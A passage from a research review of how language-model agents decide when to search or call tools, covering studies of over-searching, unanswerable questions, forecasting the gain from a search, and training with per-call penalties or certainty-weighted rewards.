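With reasoning on, agents stopped earlier but did not clearly become more selective. Qwen3-32B answered 97 percent of the questions with the broken tool, up from 11 percent without reasoning. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered 47 percent of questions before getting any real result. Its average success over the four schedules tested still rose from 46 to 54 percent. The contrast was +0.01, but the interval, from −0.18 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out much, because an agent that stops so early leaves few late decisions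 to compare.

The extreme counts in the first table therefore describe agents without reasoning, under a prompt that gave them no reason to finish quickly. The study used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol to label text but did not test either as an agent. Given the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, stronger models may not fail as badly.

### From a staged failure to real searches

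The finding is well supported for the models tested. The researchers fixed nineteen predictions in advance, then repeated the main tests on 300 new questions, and all nineteen held. The pattern also appeared on FEVER, a set of claims to mark as supported or refuted. The enforced rule raised success there by 13 to 20 points, partly because a guess is right half the time.

However, real search engines seldom return five paragraphs on unrelated subjects. In a harder version, the failed results were on the right topic but lacked the answer. The models called 84 to 97 percent of these results useless, and after five such judgments they stopped searching and answered on between 2 and 23 percent of the questions. They still usually kept searching despite their own judgments, but the higher rates are well above Qwen3-8B's rate with unrelated paragraphs, where it answered in one run out of 292.

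The scoring also matters, because an agent earned nothing for saying that it could not find the answer, so guessing from memory was always at least as good. HotpotQA also asks about subjects that have Wikipedia articles, and a large model may well remember those articles. After five useless searches for the opening year of the Harrow Lane baths, the best response would probably be to tell the user that the search had failed.

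*From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for persistence, that making a search distorts the model's judgment of the results. The team collected 245 searches whose Google results three annotators agreed were irrelevant, so the right next step was to try a new query instead of opening a page. Models did this roughly 15 to 30 percent more often when the prompt presented the results as outside information than when it presented them as the product of the model's own search.

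The two studies conflict less than they seem to. *From Inertia to Objectivity* recorded what the models did next, not how they judged the results, so its models may have recognised the pages as irrelevant and opened them anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the models judged results that followed their own searches and were nearly always right. But an unrelated paragraph is easier to dismiss than a plausible search listing, so the models' judgments could be somewhat distorted in harder cases.

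Agents with working search tools also keep searching for too long. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) followed six open models through 830 difficult questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test with a fixed library in which people have marked the relevant documents. Agents usually found their useful evidence early. Runs that ended in a right answer stopped soon afterwards, while runs that ended in a wrong one continued much longer without finding the remaining evidence. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, compared with 33 for the least accurate, GPT-OSS-120B.

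Harder questions could explain this pattern, as they could in Kale's tests. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what the extra searches achieved. They asked seven research agents for an answer at intermediate steps, on a side branch, and found that four came close to their final accuracy after several steps, then kept searching with little benefit. On the same test, a controller outside the agent, which could tell it to continue, change direction or stop, saved 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by 3 percent on average. Because the controller could also redirect the search, these gains may not be due only to stopping.

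Neither study asked the agents what they thought of each result, so the studies show that agents waste searches with real retrieval, but not that the agents knew they were doing so.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Some questions can't be answered, and the right response is to say so. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built OverSearchQA, a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones ask about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia.

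On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, a relative increase of 24.0 percent. It also lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions from 54.7 to 47.7 percent, a relative decrease of 12.8 percent.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the average drop in how often models declined unanswerable questions. It declined 60.8 percent of them without search and 27.5 percent with it. The other eight models averaged 52.7 percent without search and 50.2 percent with it, and one of them, Kimi-K2, declined slightly more with search. The eight models' average share of correct answers rose from 58.0 to 70.7 percent, so search did far more good than harm for most of them.

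The harm grew as a model searched more. When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19, its correct answers levelled off after about seven searches, while its correct abstentions fell from 52.3 to 46.3 percent. Each correct response went from using the equivalent of 722 tokens to 9,120.

A likely reason is that web pages rarely indicate that something is unknown. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that the question had no answer. When all the retrieved documents suggested this, models declined to answer at least 89 percent of the time. An agent that finds nothing about the 2030 winner can't easily tell whether the answer is unknown or its query was poor, so it may search again.

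A prompt telling six of the models that they could decline to answer did raise correct abstentions, from 50.2 to 60.2 percent, but it lowered correct answers by 1.5 percentage points.

### Searching to confirm a guess

Agents may also keep searching to confirm their own ideas. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. For every model examined, this information came from the model's own reasoning, rather than from anything it had retrieved, in more than half of the queries, and the share grew as the search went on. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

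Starting from a guess is not a bad way to search. The trouble comes when nothing confirms it. The researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus library and left the search tool running. They compared the results with those from the same models without any tools. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right:

| Questions solved | No tools | Search, supporting documents removed |
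|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six models did worse with this search tool, which could return only irrelevant or misleading pages, than with no search tool. With it, they got many questions wrong that they could answer correctly from memory.

The prompts exaggerate the difference by an unknown amount. Models without tools were told to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while models with search were told to check rigorously across several sources and give a final answer once they had collected enough information. A searching model that found no support might therefore have withheld an answer it would have given under the other prompt. Separating the effect of the prompts from the effect of searching would require giving the searching models the same encouragement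 to guess.

Memory also inflates scores on ordinary search tests. *LiveBrowseComp* introduced 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model got less than 2 percent right. With search, eleven models averaged 28 to 43 percent, compared with 51 to 77 percent on the older BrowseComp questions. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31 percent of the new questions and 30 percent of the old ones.

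## Training and testing the decision to search

The prompts and harness rules in the previous sections change what an agent does without changing the model. Training can change the model's own decisions, but a developer first needs to compare results with and without a search to learn which searches are worth making.

In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) saved an agent's state and resumed it twice from the same point. The agent had to answer with the information it already had in one branch, and could make up to three searches before answering in the other.

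### Measuring what a search adds

Answers vary from run to run, so the researchers ran each branch several times, usually four. The gain from searching is the difference between the two success rates:

gain = *p*(search) − *p*(no search)

This is the same difference as in the cost rule at the start of the report, but measured instead of assumed.

On a question about Leonard Nathan's birthplace, the agent was right in one of four runs without search and all four with it, so the estimated gain from search is 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75. Four runs give only a rough estimate for any one question, and Ning and colleagues corrected their overall statistics for this.

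The main cost setting corresponds to valuing a right answer at 20 cents and pricing tokens at one dollar per million. Searching used about 7,000 extra tokens, which cost 0.7 cents, so it is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 3.5 percentage points. On the birthplace question, that increase was worth 15 cents.

The main test had 1,632 questions that each require combining facts from Wikipedia. The agent was a DeepSeek Flash model, and smaller tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-4B. Search raised the Flash model's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, to about 72 percent. The gain varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points, so predicting it well could be valuable.

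### Predicting the gain

Before seeing any outcomes, a DeepSeek model estimated the agent's chance of success in each of the two branches. The difference between these estimates is its predicted gain. The predictions had a root-mean-square error of 28 points, while predicting the average gain for every question would have given an error of 21 points. In a smaller test, Qwen3-4B's predictions had an error of 48 points, compared with 18 points for predicting the average.

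The researchers then corrected the DeepSeek forecasts using results from 120 earlier questions. This made them much better at predicting whether the agent would succeed, but no better at predicting the gain. To see how both can be true, let the level be the average of the two success chances. The expected Brier score, the squared error introduced earlier, then splits into three parts:

expected Brier score = (level error)² + ¼ × (gain error)² + random variation

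A forecaster can estimate a question's difficulty correctly overall and still be a poor guide to whether to search. Suppose it gives the birthplace question a 60 percent chance of being answered correctly without search and 65 percent with it, when the true chances are 25 and 100 percent. Both pairs average 62.5 percent, but the forecaster predicts a gain of 5 points from searching when the true gain is 75.

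The corrected forecasts had a Brier score 16.2 percent lower than forecasts that used the average success rates, and 99.9 percent of that improvement came from the level. Simple prediction models trained on up to 1,100 questions with the same agent and search tool didn't help much either. The best explained 0.7 percent of the variation in gain, which could be chance.

These results weaken the case for using uncertainty to decide when to search, but they don't show that the gain from searching is unpredictable. The DeepSeek model made its forecasts with reasoning off, and the researchers didn't try probes on its activations.

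In a test of a simple rule based on uncertainty, the agent answered each question twice from memory and searched only if the answers differed. The two answers agreed 65 percent of the time. Compared with always searching, the rule saved 1,241 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 1.87 points, a net loss of 1.25 points at the main token price. The two trial answers used 2,210 tokens. Even without counting those tokens, the rule would have done slightly worse than always searching.

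Always searching is hard to beat at these prices. A selector that saw two scored runs with search and two without before choosing gained only 2.5 points over always searching. No real agent could use that selector, because scoring the runs requires knowing the answer. Choosing better when to search would matter more if searches were expensive.

### Rewarding only the right answer

SearchHorizonBench tests only the model's judgment, since the software controls whether the agent searches. Training could improve that judgment, make the model more likely to act on it, or just change how often the model calls tools. A change in call rate alone would reduce either under-use or over-use and increase the other, so a fall in both suggests that the model is choosing better.

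In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Zeng and colleagues attribute the overuse of tools to rewards that don't penalize tool calls and to models underestimating what they can do without tools. They tested both causes by retraining models, again giving them a Python interpreter for math problems rather than a search tool.

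A problem counted as easy if a model solved it without the tool in at least four of eight tries. The results below are for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. ReTool-32B is an open model that had already gone through reinforcement learning with the interpreter.

| | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Easy problems right, no tool | Easy problems right, tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
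| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98.0% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99.3% | 94.2% |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 2.90 | 98.1% | 91.8% |

GPT-5.2 rarely used the interpreter. Gemini 3 Pro and ReTool-32B used it about as often on problems they could solve unaided as on problems they couldn't. Having the tool seems to have lowered accuracy on easy problems, but the method exaggerates the drop. The same eight tries were used to identify the easy problems and to calculate the no-tool score, so some problems counted as easy through luck.

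To test whether models underrate themselves, Zeng and colleagues trained two models to prefer attempts with few calls over attempts at the same problem with many. ReTool-32B's calls per problem fell from 2.5 to 0.5 on GSM8K but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on the 2025 AIME, a much harder contest, so the training didn't lower its call rate evenly. Its accuracy rose on both. These results don't establish that the model had underrated itself, because training it to prefer fewer calls would reduce its calls whatever had made them so frequent.

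The evidence about rewards is more direct. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward only for right answers, its calls per AIME problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. They then continued the training with a reward that subtracted 0.05 points per call from each right answer, except those reached with the fewest calls. A right answer earned two points more than a wrong one, so a call still increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

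| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 92.3%, 2.2 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls |
| Reward with a cost per call | 92.4%, 0.3 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |

The penalty removed most of the calls on easy problems and about half or more on the hard ones. A likely reason for the difference is that training compares attempts at the same problem. When nearly all the attempts are right, their scores differ mainly because of the number of calls, but when many are wrong, correctness matters far more. A fixed penalty per call can therefore teach a model to be somewhat selective. The drop on AIME 2024 suggests that the penalty may also remove useful calls, though the drop could be chance because each contest has only 30 problems.

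### Training on written reasons

An earlier approach taught models by example. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o split questions into steps, mark whether each step needed a tool (a code interpreter, web search or a way to ask the user), and write a reason for the choice. They then fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on these worked solutions.

On questions involving recent facts, Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls fell from 2.05 to 1.05 per question and its accuracy rose from 56 to 67 percent. The model had learned to stop repeating searches. But each question combined a fact that changes quickly with one that changes slowly, so each needed about one search. A model that searched once on every question would have had nearly the same call rate.

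The math results are a better test of selectivity. Qian and colleagues measured over-use as the share of all questions that a model could answer unaided but used a tool on anyway:

| Over-use | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.2% | 37.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 30.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 35.6% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 12.5% | 7.8% |

On MATH, a set of harder problems, Llama's calls per problem fell from 1.93 to 0.88, but its over-use hardly changed. It still used the tool on about the same number of problems that it could have solved alone.

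The training data also labelled each step the same way for every model, so Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B learned the same boundary between searching and not searching, even though they get different facts right. Such labels can train a model to search for facts that change quickly, but not for stable facts that it happens to have wrong, like the opening year of the Harrow Lane baths.

### Adding certainty to the reward

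Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make training respond to the model's own certainty. Their method, TRUST, gives the model four possible actions: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or say that it can't fulfil the request. The model reasons, names an action and carries it out in the same response. In the simplest version, each training step works like this:

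1. The model writes four responses to the same request.
2. The software computes each response's perplexity, exp(−average log probability per token). A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean less certainty.
3. It takes the average perplexity of the responses with a wrong action and subtracts the average for those with the right one. The result is the margin, *m*.
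4. It converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1, *c* = σ(*m* / 0.1), where σ is the logistic function that the probes also used.
5. It gives each response a reward equal to format score + content score + *c* × action score.

The action score is 3 for the right action. It is 2 if the model confused calling a tool with answering directly, or confused asking the user with declining, and 1 for any other mistake. If the right responses have an average perplexity of 1.1 and the wrong ones 1.3, *m* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.88. If the model is more certain of the wrong responses by the same amount, *c* falls to 0.12.

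Oddly, this reward still gives a model two thirds of the action score for answering from memory when it should have called a tool, although that error matters most for search. The reward also uses the same *c* for all four responses. Because training compares responses within the group, none of them earns more than the others for widening the margin. Instead, *c* changes how much the choice of action counts relative to format and content, and the choice counts least when the model is confidently wrong. It isn't clear why this should correct overconfidence.

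It seems to have worked anyway, at least on When2Call, a collection of requests that test the choice between the four actions. The baseline used the same training with *c* fixed at 1:

| | Accuracy | Unsupported tool calls | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| Baseline training | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison | 80.5% | 10.1% | 5.9% |

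The baseline nearly eliminated unsupported calls but made the model answer directly more often when it shouldn't have. TRUST reduced both errors compared with the untrained model, so it did more than change the average call rate. The results don't distinguish better judgment from better follow-through, because the model names and carries out the action together, and the format score rewards matching the two.

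Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped. The overlap was 34.5 percent before training, 70.2 percent after baseline training and 35.3 percent after TRUST. Baseline training made the model's certainty a much worse guide to whether its decision was right, while TRUST left it about as informative as before.

The improvement didn't carry over to web search. On BFCL-V4, a broad test of tool use, TRUST raised Qwen3-4B's overall score from 38.6 to 48.0 percent, but its web search score fell from 6 to 3 percent, the same score as baseline training produced. A version of TRUST that trained a different model on whole conversations scored 27 percent on web search, compared with 22 percent for its baseline. When2Call mainly tests whether a model can tell if the available tools fit a request and if the user has supplied the necessary details.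 The model can find both in the prompt, but the prompt doesn't show whether the model's memory is reliable.

### Training on measured consequences

Running the alternatives from the same point, as SearchHorizonBench does, can also produce training data. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved 1,036 decision points from simulated tasks and tried every permitted type of action at each: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They scored each outcome for success, cost and serious errors, then trained a small separate model to rank the actions.

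This controller chooses the type of action, and the agent carries it out. The controller overrides the agent's judgment but, like probe-guided decoding and the enforced stopping rule, leaves the agent's weights unchanged. If it proposes the same type of action three times in a row, it returns control to the agent for the rest of the task. The controller raised Qwen3-4B's overall score on the simulated tasks by up to 0.0575.

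The training data was noisy because the researchers ran each action only once. On the birthplace question, the agent would guess right from memory a quarter of the time, and in those cases a single run of each branch would show no gain from searching.

Other recent work trains the agent itself. In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) reward a search agent using estimates of whether it can reliably continue without searching and how much the retrieved evidence changes that reliability. They report a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than strong existing search agents on seven question sets. Their reward mainly targets the agent's judgment of whether it needs to search, while *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to act on what they believe.

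### Under-use and over-use on the same tasks

*From Knowing to Acting*, the benchmark by Li and colleagues that scores judgment and action separately, also measures under-use and over-use of tools. Of its 1,076 tasks, 310 require tools throughout, 398 require none, and 368 require them only in part, such as a request for the capital of France and today's weather there.

Each error is a share of all the tools that the model chose or the task required, calculated once for the model's judgment and once for its calls:

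under-use = required tools left out / all tools chosen or required

over-use = unnecessary tools chosen / all tools chosen or required

If a model answers the question about France by calling a weather service and an encyclopedia, when only the weather service was necessary, over-use is one half and under-use is zero. If it calls only the encyclopedia, both are one half. On tasks that require no tools, any call makes over-use 1, so average over-use across these tasks is the share in which the model calls a tool.

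The table gives the averages for five of the stronger models, all with reasoning:

| | Under-use where tools were required: judgment | Under-use: action | Over-use where none were required: judgment | Over-use: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 18.6% | 5.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 55.3% | 85.6% |
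| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.5% | 2.5% | 66.6% | 82.7% |

All five models almost always recognised when a task required tools. GPT-5 was by far the best at recognising when a task didn't, but still called a tool on 41.5 percent of those tasks. GPT-5.5 left out far fewer necessary tools than GPT-5 but called unnecessary ones much more often. On these two groups of tasks, the newer model seems to call tools more readily rather than choose better when to use them.

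The mixed tasks give stronger evidence of a gap between judgment and action. When GPT-5 only had to say which tools it needed, its under-use was 10.3 percent and its over-use 3.7 percent. When it carried out the tasks, these rose to 36.5 and 26.8 percent. A shift toward using more tools or fewer can't explain this, because both errors increased. Part of the increase may come from the tasks being harder to carry out, since a model that picks the wrong tool for a step makes both errors. GPT-5.5 had less under-use, at 15.7 percent, but more over-use, at 34.3 percent.

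When the researchers added ten irrelevant tools to the list, models got both the judgment and the action right less often in all three groups of tasks.

The over-use figures probably include some useful calls, because the benchmark labels each task the same way for every model without checking whether that model can do it alone. GPT-5 solved 60.8 percent of the tasks labelled as needing no tool, GPT-5.5 solved 86.7 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which called tools most often of the three, solved 96.2 percent. But the models also differ in other ways, and the language model that graded the answers may have favoured those that relied on tools. Running the same tasks without tools, as Ning and colleagues did for search, would show which calls were unnecessary.
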